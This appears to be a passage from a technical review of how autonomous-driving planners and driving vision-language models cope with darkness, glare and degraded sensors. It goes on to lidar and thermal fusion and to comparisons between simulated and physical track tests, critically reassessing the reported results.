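The recorded car is stationary in most of the NAVSIM scenes and should usually stay where it is, so the pedestrian can correctly have no effect on the plan. The researchers repeated these scenes with the policies' speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the plan made without seeing the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's later position. Seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). This is strong evidence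 that the policies react too little to pedestrians in this test. The researchers did not relight the frames at these speeds, so the result does not show how darkness affects a plan when the car is moving towards someone.

### Whether the new plans are worse

Careful drivers slow down at night because they need to be able to stop within the distance they can see. Yang and colleagues, however, assume that lighting should not change what a driver does. A policy that slowed in every relit frame would have a large *I* and a low ratio, so its caution would make it fail the test. DiffusionDriveV2's 8% reduction in speed may be a sensible response to darkness.

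Xie and colleagues also put their driving questions to people, who found degraded images harder to interpret. Averaged across 15 types of corruption, including darkness, people's scores fell from 47.7 to 38.3 on questions about other road users and from 69.5 to 54.1 on questions about the car's own behaviour. A plan that stays exactly the same when the image becomes hard to read isn't necessarily a good one.

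The assumption is more reasonable for the frames in this study than for night driving in general, because the pedestrians are close enough for ordinary headlights to reach and the detector still finds most of them. A driver who sees a person ten metres ahead should react in much the same way by day and night.

The direction of the change is more informative than its size. Darkness may justify driving more slowly, but not driving faster and closer to a pedestrian, so the results for DiffusionDrive, LTF and SimLingo are worrying whether or not one accepts the assumption.

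Even so, a faster plan isn't always dangerous. In the original frames, DiffusionDrive planned only half the distance the human drove. A 37% increase brings this to about 0.69 of the human's distance, which is still well short. SimLingo already planned more than twice the human's distance, so a further 16% is more serious. The researchers report collision rates with the pedestrian visible and removed, but not for the relit frames.

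The tests were also open-loop, so they do not show whether a policy that speeds up in one frame would keep accelerating or brake in the next, when the pedestrian appears larger.

Lidar could explain DiffusionDriveV2's caution, because the filter changed only the camera image. However, the policy's training also differs from DiffusionDrive's, and AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, which do not use lidar, did not speed up either. A fair test would compare the same policy with and without lidar.

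### Predictions from Boston tested in Singapore

People drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. Yang and colleagues used the Boston frames to make seven predictions about the policies, and fixed them before calculating any results for Singapore. They tested the predictions on five policies, leaving out Alpamayo 1.5 because NVIDIA released it after they had fixed the predictions.

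Four predictions held. The filter again moved every policy's plan further than removing the pedestrian did, and SimLingo again collided most. The order of the policies by planned distance was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Their order by steadiness had a correlation of 0.60, the minimum the researchers had set. With only five policies, a random order would reach 0.60 about one time in six, so the steadiness result is weak evidence.

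The other three predictions failed. Two policies may have responded to pedestrians more than predicted, and only 60% of the individual scores stayed within the ranges measured in Boston. The directions in which the two edits moved the plans were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The lighting result also takes little data to obtain, since 14 frames were enough to establish a ratio below 1 for each policy. But the researchers used the same filter in both cities, so the test shows only that the policies' response to the filter carries over to a new city. It does not show that they respond similarly to a real night. The researchers plan to replace the filter with recorded or physically rendered lighting.

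### Low-light tests of other planners

Other studies have measured path error and collisions on darkened nuScenes images, without removing pedestrians. *RoCA* tested the end-to-end planner SparseDrive. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark RoboDriveBench and used it to test two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, and several planners based on vision-language models. The path errors are averages over three seconds.

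| Planner | Path error, clear | Path error, dark | Collisions, clear | Collisions, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.65 m | 0.58 m | 0.14% | 0.145% |
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.84 m | 0.13% | 0.35% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.77 m | 0.22% | 0.45% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.85 m | 0.29% | 0.50% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.55% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 m | 0.65 m | 0.18% | 0.31% |
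| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | 0.39 m | 0.57 m | 0.14% | 0.25% |

In *RoCA*'s tests, motion blur raised SparseDrive's path error to 0.73 metres and its collision rate to 0.37%. In low light, the path error was 11% lower than on clear images, and the collision rate rose by 0.005 percentage points, less than one case in a validation set of about 6,000 samples. *RoCA* describes a significant drop in performance under both conditions, but these results support that only for blur.

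Darkness is unlikely to have improved the planning. SparseDrive also receives data on the car's own motion, which can be enough to predict much of a human driver's path over three seconds, so it may lose little when the image darkens. That does not explain why the error fell, and the clear and dark tests may have differed in some other way. *RoCA* shows one real, very dark scene in which SparseDrive planned a path off the drivable area. Although this is only one example, it is a reason not to treat the low-light scores as evidence that SparseDrive plans well at night.

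In RoboDriveBench, every planner's path error rose in the dark, but the size of the rise poorly predicted the change in its collision rate. VAD's path error rose by 7% while its collision rate doubled. OpenEMMA's path error rose by 15%, but its collision rate fell slightly. An average distance such as *I* therefore cannot show on its own whether a plan has become worse.

Liao and colleagues left the lidar data intact in the dark test because darkness does not affect lidar. RoboDriveVLM still lost nearly as large a share of its accuracy with lidar and radar as with cameras alone, so an intact second sensor does not guarantee a stable plan.

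### Answers that hardly depend on the image

Xie and colleagues obtained plausible answers with completely black images on multiple-choice questions as well as open ones. In their benchmark, DriveBench, GPT-4o correctly answered 59.0% of multiple-choice questions about how other road users were moving when shown clear images and 59.5% when shown black ones. LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0% in both cases because it always answered "Going Ahead". Other models did depend on the image. The largest version of Qwen2-VL, for example, fell from 60.0% with clear images to 23.5% with black ones.

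One clue in the wording was an object's position in the front camera image, because an object near the centre is probably a car driving straight ahead.

The models seldom mentioned poor visibility unless the question mentioned it. When Xie and colleagues stated in the question that the image was dark, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points and LLaVA-NeXT's by 21. Some models then replied more often that they could not tell how the object was moving. Such replies lower the accuracy score, but in a car they would be safer than a confident guess.

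Those models date from about 2024. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer ones, including Alpamayo 1.5, with glare, fog, motion blur and objects on the lens, but not darkness. The glare is a bright spot like the one Mots'oehli and colleagues used, but strong enough to turn its centre white.

The effect of glare depended on the questions. On questions from French driving theory tests, no model's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point. On questions that required counting or locating objects, four of the five models lost accuracy:

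| Model | Clear | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.5% | 37.2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0% | 45.1% |
| DriveFusionQA | 35.3% | 36.4% |

General driving knowledge probably helps more with the theory questions, so they are less useful for testing vision.

Mammen and colleagues also measured how well an uncertainty score separated correct answers from wrong ones, where 50 means no better than chance. On the counting and locating questions, glare reduced LLaVA-OneVision's result from 64.7 to 52.1. Alpamayo 1.5's result was 51.7 even on clear images. A car could not rely on an uncertainty score this close to chance to decide when to slow down or hand control back to the driver.

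Closed-loop tests would show whether wrong answers lead to bad driving, but many of these models drive poorly even without added degradation. *BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) connected four driving vision-language models to CARLA through a second model that turned their answers into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each combination of models completed only 3% to 13% of 220 routes without a violation. Success rates this low leave little room for a further drop in darkness, so measuring the effect of poor visibility requires a policy that drives well in clear conditions.

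## Driving with a degraded camera and a second sensor

A lidar supplies its own light, so darkness does not affect it, and a thermal camera records the heat that objects emit. Either sensor might let a car keep driving when its ordinary camera records little. This possibility also matters in the dispute over Tesla's camera-only design. The planner with lidar that slowed under the night filter is only weak evidence for it, because that planner differed from the others in more than its sensors. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a second sensor helps in closed-loop driving in CARLA, one with lidar and the other with simulated thermal images.

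### Weighting each region by its reliability

Mud or a patch of glare ruins part of a camera image and leaves the rest usable. A single weight for the whole camera would either let the damaged part through or discard the good part. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, therefore built a policy that weights each region separately:

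1. One network processes the camera image. Another processes the lidar points, arranged as a map of the 32 × 32 metres ahead of the car. For every region, each network also outputs a number *V*, which is higher where the input is less reliable.
2. The policy multiplies the features in each region by exp(−η*V*), where η is a positive number learned in training. If η is 0.5, a region with a *V* of 1 keeps 61% of its strength, and one with a *V* of 6 keeps 5%.
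3. A second weight applies to each sensor as a whole. The two sensors' weights add up to 1, and neither can fall below 0.15.
4. The policy averages the weighted features and predicts four points on the car's future path.

The networks learn *V* from deliberately damaged inputs. A program corrupts a clean input and records the damage to each pixel as *M*, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). The camera network learns to multiply the clean value of *V* by exp(3*M*), so *V* for a destroyed pixel should be about 20 times its clean value.

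The program has eight camera corruptions: loss of the whole picture, patches of low-light noise, flare, mud, night, motion blur, ghost images and a colour shift. The night corruption is another uniform image filter. It lowers brightness and contrast and makes the colours warmer, but doesn't include headlight beams. The five lidar corruptions include a blocked sector and the loss of distant points in rain or fog.

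### The driving score

Tao and colleagues used CARLA's driving score, which is route completion multiplied by an infraction factor. Route completion is the percentage of the route the car drives. The infraction factor starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a penalty. *TransFuser* (2022), which introduced the main policy used for comparison, lists penalties of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light.

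A cautious policy and a reckless one can therefore score the same:

| Policy | Route completion | Infractions | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | None | 50 × 1 = 50 |
| Reckless | 100% | Hits one pedestrian | 100 × 0.50 = 50 |

This is a serious weakness in a test of poor visibility, where stopping may be the right decision.

*PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that the score can also fall as a car drives further. If a car hits one vehicle in each quarter of a route, it scores 18 by stopping halfway and 13 by finishing. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), version 2.1 of CARLA's public leaderboard has a revised penalty that gives policies more reason to finish. Tao and colleagues used the multiplied penalties but also reported route completion and the infraction factor separately.

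### Results with camera, lidar or both corrupted

The tests used Longest6, a set of 36 routes in six towns with an average length of 1.5 kilometres. None of the routes appeared in training. For each route, the researchers randomly chose one camera corruption and one lidar corruption. They ran all the routes three times with the camera corrupted, three times with the lidar corrupted and three times with both, applying the corruption to every frame. TransFuser combines the same two sensors but does not estimate their reliability.

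| Corrupted sensor | Driving score, TransFuser | Driving score, weighted policy | Infraction factor, TransFuser | Infraction factor, weighted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

With the camera corrupted, the weighted policy completed 91.2% of the route on average, compared with 84.6% for TransFuser, so it did not improve its score by stopping early. It also had a better infraction factor, but it was still far from safe. Its factor of 0.51, on routes of only 1.5 kilometres, is a heavier penalty than one collision with a vehicle would incur.

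A camera-only policy scored 18.4 with a corrupted camera. Adding an intact lidar and averaging the features from both sensors with fixed, equal weights produced a score of 14.7, so the second sensor did not help in that design. The damaged camera features still counted as much as the lidar features.

The researchers report no driving scores with both sensors intact, so it is unclear how much of the lost performance the weighting recovered. Scores had standard deviations of about 5 to 7 points across only three runs. The gain from weighting is slightly less than twice its standard error when either sensor alone is corrupted, and about two and a half times its standard error when both are.

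Training may also explain part of the gain. The weighted policy had trained on the same types of corruption, though with different random patterns and sometimes at lower severity. All the policies used the same driving data, but the paper does not state whether TransFuser also trained on corrupted copies of it. Lambertenghi and colleagues had already found that driving in simulated bad weather improved after retraining on filtered images, without a second sensor.

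To test the effect of the weighting, Tao and colleagues switched it off in their network and measured errors in the predicted path. With both sensors about half corrupted, the median error was about 1.3 metres without the weights and 0.3 metres with them. But the rest of the network had learned to use weighted features, so removing the weights could increase the error even if the weighting itself had little value.

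The study provides little evidence about night driving specifically. It does not break down the driving scores by corruption. If all eight camera corruptions were equally likely, only four or five of the 36 routes in each run used the night filter. In one night example, TransFuser misidentified gravel as road and left the carriageway in a bend, while the weighted policy finished the route.

At its stronger settings, the night filter raised the camera's average *V* to seven times its clean value but lowered the camera's overall weight in the policy by only 0.01. In separate tests with heavy generic damage, the overall sensor weights accounted for most of the improvement in the predicted path, and the regional weights added a smaller correction. Yet the policy continued to use badly damaged images. With 90% damage to the camera image, the camera features had an average weight of 0.38, compared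 with 0.34 for the intact lidar.

### Thermal images for an unchanged policy

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models*, left the driving policy unchanged and altered its input. Their network, FusionProxy, merges an ordinary image and a thermal image into a single colour image. It learned this by imitating two diffusion models that are far too slow for driving. CILRS, an older policy trained on ordinary CARLA images, then uses the merged image to issue driving commands ten times a second.

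The table compares CILRS with and without the thermal information. The night tests include glare.

| Town and condition | Success, camera only | Success, with thermal | Collisions, camera only | Collisions, with thermal | Lane infractions per route, camera only | Lane infractions per route, with thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town02, heavy fog | 52.4% | 96.5% | 42.0 | 3.5 | 5.82 | 0.74 |
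| Town03, heavy fog | 48.2% | 93.8% | 46.5 | 5.2 | 6.10 | 0.95 |
| Town02, night glare | 55.1% | 94.2% | 38.5 | 4.8 | 5.45 | 0.82 |
| Town03, night glare | 50.8% | 91.5% | 43.2 | 6.5 | 5.90 | 1.10 |

The paper states that success rose by 38.7 to 44.1 percentage points, but the figures in its table give gains of 39.1 to 45.6. Its summary of the Town02 tests reports a rise from 52.4% to 86.5%, a gain of only 34.1 points. The paper also labels the collision figures "collisions per route", which is hard to reconcile with success rates around 50%. In every row, the success and collision figures total between 93 and 100, so the collision figures are probably percentages of runs with a collision.

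Even the smallest of these gains is large. The researchers do not report the number of runs or a result for clear weather, so it is unknown how precise the gains are or how much of the lost performance they recover.

### A thermal signal made from object labels

Guo and colleagues derived the simulated thermal image from segmentation labels, not from a simulation of heat. CARLA can produce such labels directly from its description of the scene. If they used CARLA's own labels, neither fog nor darkness affected the thermal signal.

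A simulated thermal image made from labels contains information that a real thermal camera would lack. Real thermal detection depends on a temperature difference between an object and its background, and thermal images often have weaker edges than colour images, as *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection* (2025) explains. A parked car that has cooled to the temperature of its surroundings may be hard for a real camera to distinguish, but it can have a sharp outline at any distance in an image made from labels.

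CARLA has a separate label for road lines, and the researchers do not state how they converted each class into thermal brightness. If lines and asphalt had different values, the policy received clear lane markings through dense fog. A real thermal camera would probably not show them, because paint is usually nearly the same temperature as the asphalt around it. The review *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman, 2022) describes tests in which thermal cameras could not detect lane markings or recognise traffic signs, while near-infrared cameras could.

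Lane infractions fell by 81% to 87% in the simulation, a surprisingly large improvement for a sensor that shows little lane paint. This could have happened even if the simulated image contained no lane lines. Real thermal cameras can distinguish the road from its surroundings, and a car that detects obstacles earlier may swerve out of its lane less often.

The case for thermal cameras is much stronger for detecting people and animals. Li and colleagues cite a thermal camera range of 165 metres for detecting pedestrians at night, compared with 59 metres for a near-infrared camera with its own lamp. In fog tests, oncoming headlights caused no glare in the thermal images.

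Guo and colleagues also tested FusionProxy on real pairs of ordinary and thermal images. It raised an object detector's average precision from 58.2 to 75.2, and a segmentation network's score from 49.1 to 65.4. These results are evidence that FusionProxy helps perception, but they do not show how much of the improvement in simulated driving would carry over to real roads.

### What lidar can recover

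Lidar measures shape, so it can locate kerbs, barriers, vehicles and people in the dark, but it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. In Tao and colleagues' tests, a policy that used only lidar often ran red lights.

Distance measurements also reveal almost nothing about lane paint, which is nearly flat. A real lidar can often still distinguish paint from asphalt, because the strength of a return depends partly on how well the surface reflects the laser. The simulated lidar in Tao and colleagues' study could not do this, because they used CARLA 0.9.10. The notes for CARLA's *release 0.9.10* (2020) give a formula in which the strength of a return depends only on distance and on how much the air weakens the beam, so paint and asphalt at the same distance produce equally strong returns.

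Any benefit from lidar in that experiment must have come from the shape of the scene. The simulation may understate how much a real lidar would help a car find its lane, but the label-based thermal images probably overstate how much a real thermal camera would help.

### Failures with a common cause

Both studies corrupted the sensors deliberately. Guo and colleagues degraded the ordinary image while supplying a thermal signal made from labels. Tao and colleagues corrupted both sensors in one set of runs, but sampled the two corruptions independently. Real failures can share a cause, which makes them coincide much more often than independent ones.

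Suppose a camera and a lidar each fail on 1% of the distance driven. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of it. If half of each sensor's failures happen in the same fog, both fail on at least 0.5%, or 50 times as much.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, find it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently in some conditions, such as when a low sun blinds a camera but radar still measures distance. Similarly, lidar still works in darkness. The assumption fails in fog, which both scatters visible light and removes lidar returns. Thermal cameras may cope better, as Li and colleagues cite tests in which fog affected thermal cameras significantly less than near-infrared ones.

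Worn paint also affects both sensors, because the damage is to the road marking itself. A line that has lost its glass beads reflects less light from both the laser and the headlights. Where the paint is completely gone, neither sensor can detect the line.

Possenti and colleagues also warn about calibration errors, which shift one sensor's data relative to another's while each sensor still appears to work normally. Guo and colleagues measured this effect by shifting and rotating real images out of alignment. With shifts of up to 20 pixels and rotations of up to 5°, the segmentation score fell only from 65.4 to 63.2. At 30 pixels and 10°, it fell to 49.8, almost the same as with the ordinary image alone.

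Sensors that fail independently do not guarantee independent decisions. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that combining several sensors in one processing channel makes the whole channel depend on all of them working properly. Separate channels may also make errors together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that errors cannot be assumed to be independent even when networks use different data, although its experiments did not compare cameras with lidar.

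A more realistic test would choose the weather first and use it to determine how much each sensor degrades. For example, a single fog density would set both the contrast of the camera image and the range of the lidar. Possenti and colleagues have released software with 94 types of sensor fault, but it processes camera, lidar and radar data separately, so testers would have to coordinate the faults themselves. Its severity levels are also not calibrated against measurements of real degraded sensors.

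## The same driving network on a simulated and a physical track

Measuring how well simulated failures predict physical ones requires driving in both settings. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) did this with a 1:16 scale electric car and its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track. The physical track is 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. The researchers built the simulated scene from a high-resolution photograph of the track and matched the virtual camera's field of view, height and frame rate to the real camera's. The car followed the middle of the track at up to 1.4 metres per second, with no traffic.

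The study tested three lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. One copy of each learned from 30 laps of manual driving in the simulator, and another from 30 laps on the physical track. The simulated and physical cars therefore shared a network design but not trained weights, so differences between their results may come from the training as well as from the simulation. All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

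The simulator calculates the car's distance from the centre line, but the physical car has no sensor for it. The researchers used a CycleGAN to make simulated images look real, then trained another network to estimate the car's position from the converted images. They tested this network on 6,638 real images, for which they had placed the car by hand. The average error was 2.3 centimetres, or about 4% of the track's width.

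### Similar steering, different paths

The distribution of steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulated and physical tracks for any of the three networks. The distribution of positions on the track differed for all three, but the difference was large only for Chauffeur and was negligible for Epoch.

The researchers also measured each network's uncertainty. They ran the same image through the network repeatedly, switching off random parts of it each time, and calculated how much the predicted steering angle varied. Uncertainty was higher on the physical track for all three networks, but the difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch.

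Matching steering distributions are weak evidence that two cars drive alike, because a distribution shows how often each steering angle occurs but not where on the track. A car that makes every steering movement half a second late has the same distribution as one that makes them on time. At 1.4 metres per second, the late car starts each bend 70 centimetres too far along, which is more than the width of the track. Stocco and colleagues warn that the steering data alone would have led them to conclude, wrongly, that driving behaviour transfers well between the simulated and physical tracks.

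The physical cars also corrected their course more often and more sharply. The researchers suggest this happened because real images are noisier and a real car takes time to respond to commands. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* later separated these causes with a similar small car. In one set-up, the real car drove using simulated images, which removes errors in the simulated motion but keeps those in the images. In another, it used real images with virtual obstacles added, which came closer to fully real driving. Differences in perception affected the car's behaviour more than differences in motion did.

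That study used two rooms, one with lane markings 10 centimetres wide and the other with markings 3 centimetres wide on a floor of a different colour. The rooms also differed in track shape and background, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the markings.

### The same filters in both worlds

To make the cars fail, Stocco and colleagues applied 19 filters from the ImageNet-C set to the live camera images, at five severity levels. Each network drove one lap on the simulated track and one on the physical track for every combination of filter and severity. The room stayed normally lit and a program altered the physical car's camera images, so these laps did not test driving in real darkness or fog.

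The table combines the results of the three networks. A clean lap is one in which the car never left the track.

| Type of filter | Laps in each world | Clean laps, simulated | Clean laps, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 25% | 28% |
| Blur | 75 | 28% | 17% |
| Weather | 60 | 7% | 12% |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 40% | 16% |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 67% | 78% |
| All | 285 | 31% | 28% |

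The paper concludes that filters cause more failures in the real world, but the totals are close, with 206 physical failures and 197 simulated ones. The physical cars did worse only with blur and with the brightness, contrast and saturation filters. Epoch failed in 72 laps on the physical track and 77 in simulation.

The car recovered from failures more often in simulation, where it returned to the track and finished the lap in 45 of 197 failures. On the physical track, it did so in 15 of 206.

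The brightness, contrast and saturation filters are the most relevant to visibility, and they showed the largest gap between simulation and the physical track. The simulated cars drove 18 clean laps and the physical ones only 7, so at least 11 of the 18 clean simulated laps had a matching physical lap that failed. DAVE-2 and Chauffeur account for the whole difference in the totals. None of these filters represents night, because the brightness filter in ImageNet-C only brightens the image.

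The researchers also compared each simulated lap with its physical counterpart. They scored each failure by whether the car recovered and by the section of track where it happened. The scores matched in 165 of the 285 pairs (58%), were worse on the physical track in 76 and were worse in simulation in 44.

This is a strict comparison, because two cars that leave the track in different bends count as a mismatch. The published counts also allow an approximate table of passes and failures:

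| | Physical pass | Physical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | 61 | about 26 |
| Simulated failure | about 18 | about 180 |

The simulated and physical results agreed in about 84% of the pairs. If they were unrelated, they would still have agreed in about 59%, because most laps failed on both tracks. Simulated failures predicted physical failures well, with only about one in eleven being a false alarm. Simulated passes were much less reliable, since the network failed on the physical track in about three in ten of those cases.

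Each combination had only one lap on the simulated track and one on the physical track. Some of the mismatches may therefore be due to chance, since the same car might get different results on two laps of the same track.

Adversarial patterns had the opposite effect, causing more failures in simulation than on the physical track. The researchers calculated a faint pattern to mislead each network and added it to the frames. The simulated cars failed in 32 of 36 tests and the physical ones in 22, and no pattern did more harm on the physical track than in simulation. A simulator can therefore understate the harm from one perturbation and overstate it for another, so a tester cannot correct its results with a single safety margin.

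### Using uncertainty to choose physical tests

A car can pass a test in simulation but fail it on the physical track, so a developer may want to repeat the passed tests there. Stocco and colleagues examined 86 tests that the simulated cars had passed, 25 of which the physical cars failed. They asked whether the network's uncertainty in simulation could help identify which tests to repeat.

The researchers selected the tests with uncertainty above the median, which left out 44 of the 86. These 44 contained only 4 physical failures, whereas a random selection of 44 would have contained about 13. The 51% saving is not itself a finding, because a cut at the median always removes about half of the tests.

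The paper describes the missed failures as just 5%, but that is their share of all 86 tests. All four were severe, meaning the car left the track and did not recover, and they make up 19% of the 21 severe failures. The paper also estimates a saving of nearly 13 hours, but 44 tests at its stated average of five minutes would take less than four hours. Uncertainty is a good way to decide which physical tests to run first, but low uncertainty is not enough evidence that a test is safe to skip.

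### Combining two simulators

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, propose compensating for an unreliable simulator by adding a second, and call the pair digital siblings. They used Udacity, which treats the car as a rigid body, and BeamNG, which models it as masses connected by springs. They trained each network on equal numbers of images from these two simulators and the Donkey Car simulator, so the same weights drove in all three.

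The method generates roads and runs each one in two simulators, Udacity and BeamNG. It groups roads with the same number of bends and similar curvature, calculates each group's failure rate in each simulator, and multiplies the two rates. On one group of roads with three bends, DAVE-2 failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the combined rate was zero. It also drove those roads without failure in the Donkey Car simulator, which served as the reference.

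The table shows how strongly the failure rates correlated with those in the reference simulator. The researchers repeated the experiment with networks that drove on images translated to look like the real track.

| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
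| DAVE-2, translated | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, translated | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, translated | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combination had the highest correlation in four of the six cases, but two of those gains were 0.01 or less. Its clearest benefit is that it protects against choosing the worse simulator, although for Epoch with translated images it did worse than either simulator alone.

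The reference is also a simulator. To justify using it in place of the physical car, Biagiola and colleagues cite the matching steering distributions from *Mind the Gap!*, a measure that the earlier study found misleading. They show that two simulators can predict results in a third, but do not test predictions about a real car.

Multiplying the failure rates also has a serious disadvantage for visibility tests. Suppose the car fails 80% of its runs in a simulator that models veiling glare, but never fails in one with an ideal lens. The combined rate is 0.8 × 0 = 0, which hides a failure that only the more accurate simulator could reveal. Requiring both simulators to agree reduces false alarms but increases false confidence, so a tester looking for dangerous conditions should investigate a failure in either one.

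### Translating simulated images to look real

Another remedy is to change the simulated images. In *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System in CARLA*, Pahk, Shim and colleagues (2022) worked with a full-size Hyundai Ioniq and a high-speed test circuit in Daegu, South Korea. They copied the circuit into CARLA and trained a generative network to make the simulated images resemble photographs from the real circuit. A lane detector and a separate controller then drove the simulated car. CARLA paused at each step until the next command arrived.

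| | Original CARLA images | Translated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (FID) | 322 | 241 | 87 |
| Lane detection accuracy | 82.9% | 84.9% | 89.7% |
| Returned to the lane from an offset start | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | not reported |

Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from two sets of images. The value of 87 is the distance between two sets of real images. Translation closed about a third of the FID gap and slightly less than a third of the gap in detection accuracy.

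The simulated car also drove better with translated images, completing every lap and staying closer to the centre in sharp bends. Without translation it failed twice, and the paper gives two different success rates for those runs, 71.4% and 80%.

A simulated car can drive better without driving more like the real one. Pahk and colleagues measured how far the simulated car strayed from the centre of the road, but do not report how far the real car strayed in the same bends. The translated images probably removed some false alarms caused by CARLA's blurred lane lines, but the experiment does not show that the remaining errors match those of the real car.

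Translating a simulated image may undo the wear a tester has added to its lane markings. The real circuit had clear lines, and the researchers credit the translation network with correcting incomplete, cracked lines in the CARLA images. Without careful settings, the network could also bend the lines, so the researchers chose the version that best preserved the original edges.

### Whether image scores predict steering

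A score such as FID can detect changes in lane lines. When Pahk and colleagues replaced the sharpest line texture in a simulated scene with the faintest, FID rose from 0 to 85. Widening the line from 12.5 to 20 centimetres raised it only to 11. But such a score measures how much images differ and does not show how a driving network will respond to them.

Lambertenghi and Stocco tested this connection on 197 pairs of simulated and real frames from the *Mind the Gap!* track. They translated the simulated frames with several versions of two generators, CycleGAN and pix2pix, and compared 13 existing image scores with DAVE-2's steering errors. FID correlated with the average error at 0.64, but the correlation was not statistically significant with only six translated sets.

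How well single-image scores tracked steering error depended on the generator. The average squared difference between pixels correlated with steering error at 0.34 to 0.45 for CycleGAN, but only 0.07 to 0.12 for pix2pix. A developer who validates a score on one generator therefore cannot assume it works for another. The study's road-mask score was more consistent between the two generators.

Pix2pix is also limited for visibility tests because, in this study, it drew each image from a map that labelled pixels as road or background and contained no information about light or wear. A dark simulated scene and a bright one with the same road would produce the same map, and so the same image.

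### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues' October 2026 mapping shows how common these gaps in evidence are. Of the 235 studies they selected from 4,195 publications, 179 (76%) describe attempts to reduce the reality gap, and 222 (94%) report some procedure for validating or measuring it.

The procedures often use few kinds of measure. The researchers sorted the measures into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used at least two of these families, nine used at least three, and three used all four. A study that measures only image similarity cannot show whether better images change the car's path, or whether the new path turns a pass into a failure. The researchers also note that using several families does not prove such a connection.

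The mapping gives visibility little separate attention. It lists road markings among four visible differences between an example pair of real and simulated images, but its list of research targets has no category for lighting or worn paint. Of the 235 studies, 56 target camera perception, only three test a lane detector, and 11 test a system that keeps or changes lanes. Three use chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray.

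Lambertenghi and colleagues call for paired simulated and physical runs with a full table of passes and failures, like the approximate one above. They also recommend separating routine cases from those that narrowly pass or fail. Other researchers could then check the results, which is difficult now because 80% of the studies report no public code, data or other material.

### A matched degradation test

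For visibility, such an experiment would apply the same measured degradation to the same network in both worlds:

1. Train one network on normal images from the simulator and the real track, and use the same weights in both.
2. Degrade the real track and measure the result. A light meter gives the light on the road and the glare reaching the lens in lux. Instruments measure the worn line's Qd and retroreflectivity.
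3. Set the simulator to these values. Before driving, compare the contrast and noise of the lane line in images from matching positions.
4. Drive several laps at every severity level in both worlds, including laps without degradation.
5. Compare the results level by level, recording the car's path as well as whether it passed.

Because the levels have physical units, the comparison can measure the simulator's error. Suppose the simulated car starts to fail when the light drops to 4 lux, while the real one already fails at 10 lux. Between those values, the simulated car passes but the real one fails, so the simulator makes the network look safer than it is. An engineer can look for the cause, such as missing sensor noise, correct it and repeat the comparison.

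Driving the real car on simulated images, as in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation*, would help locate the simulator's error. If the car fails at 10 lux with real images but only at 4 lux with simulated ones, the error comes from the simulated images, not the simulated motion.

The experiment is practical with a small car. Ten laps at each combination of ten light levels and three states of wear make 300 physical laps. Stocco and colleagues needed five minutes per test, and at that rate the laps would take 25 hours. If the network passed 60 independent tests in simulation and also passed all 60 on the physical track, the true share of misleading simulated passes would probably be below 5%. Repeated laps under one condition are not fully independent, so the uncertainty would be somewhat larger.

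No published study appears to have done all of this. *Mind the Gap!* used the same filters in simulation and on the physical track, but did not define them in physical units and used separately trained networks. In the LanEvil++ experiments, researchers cast real shadows on a model road but did not drive the same vehicles in simulation. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation* matched its scenarios closely but did not vary the light or the wear of the markings in a controlled way.

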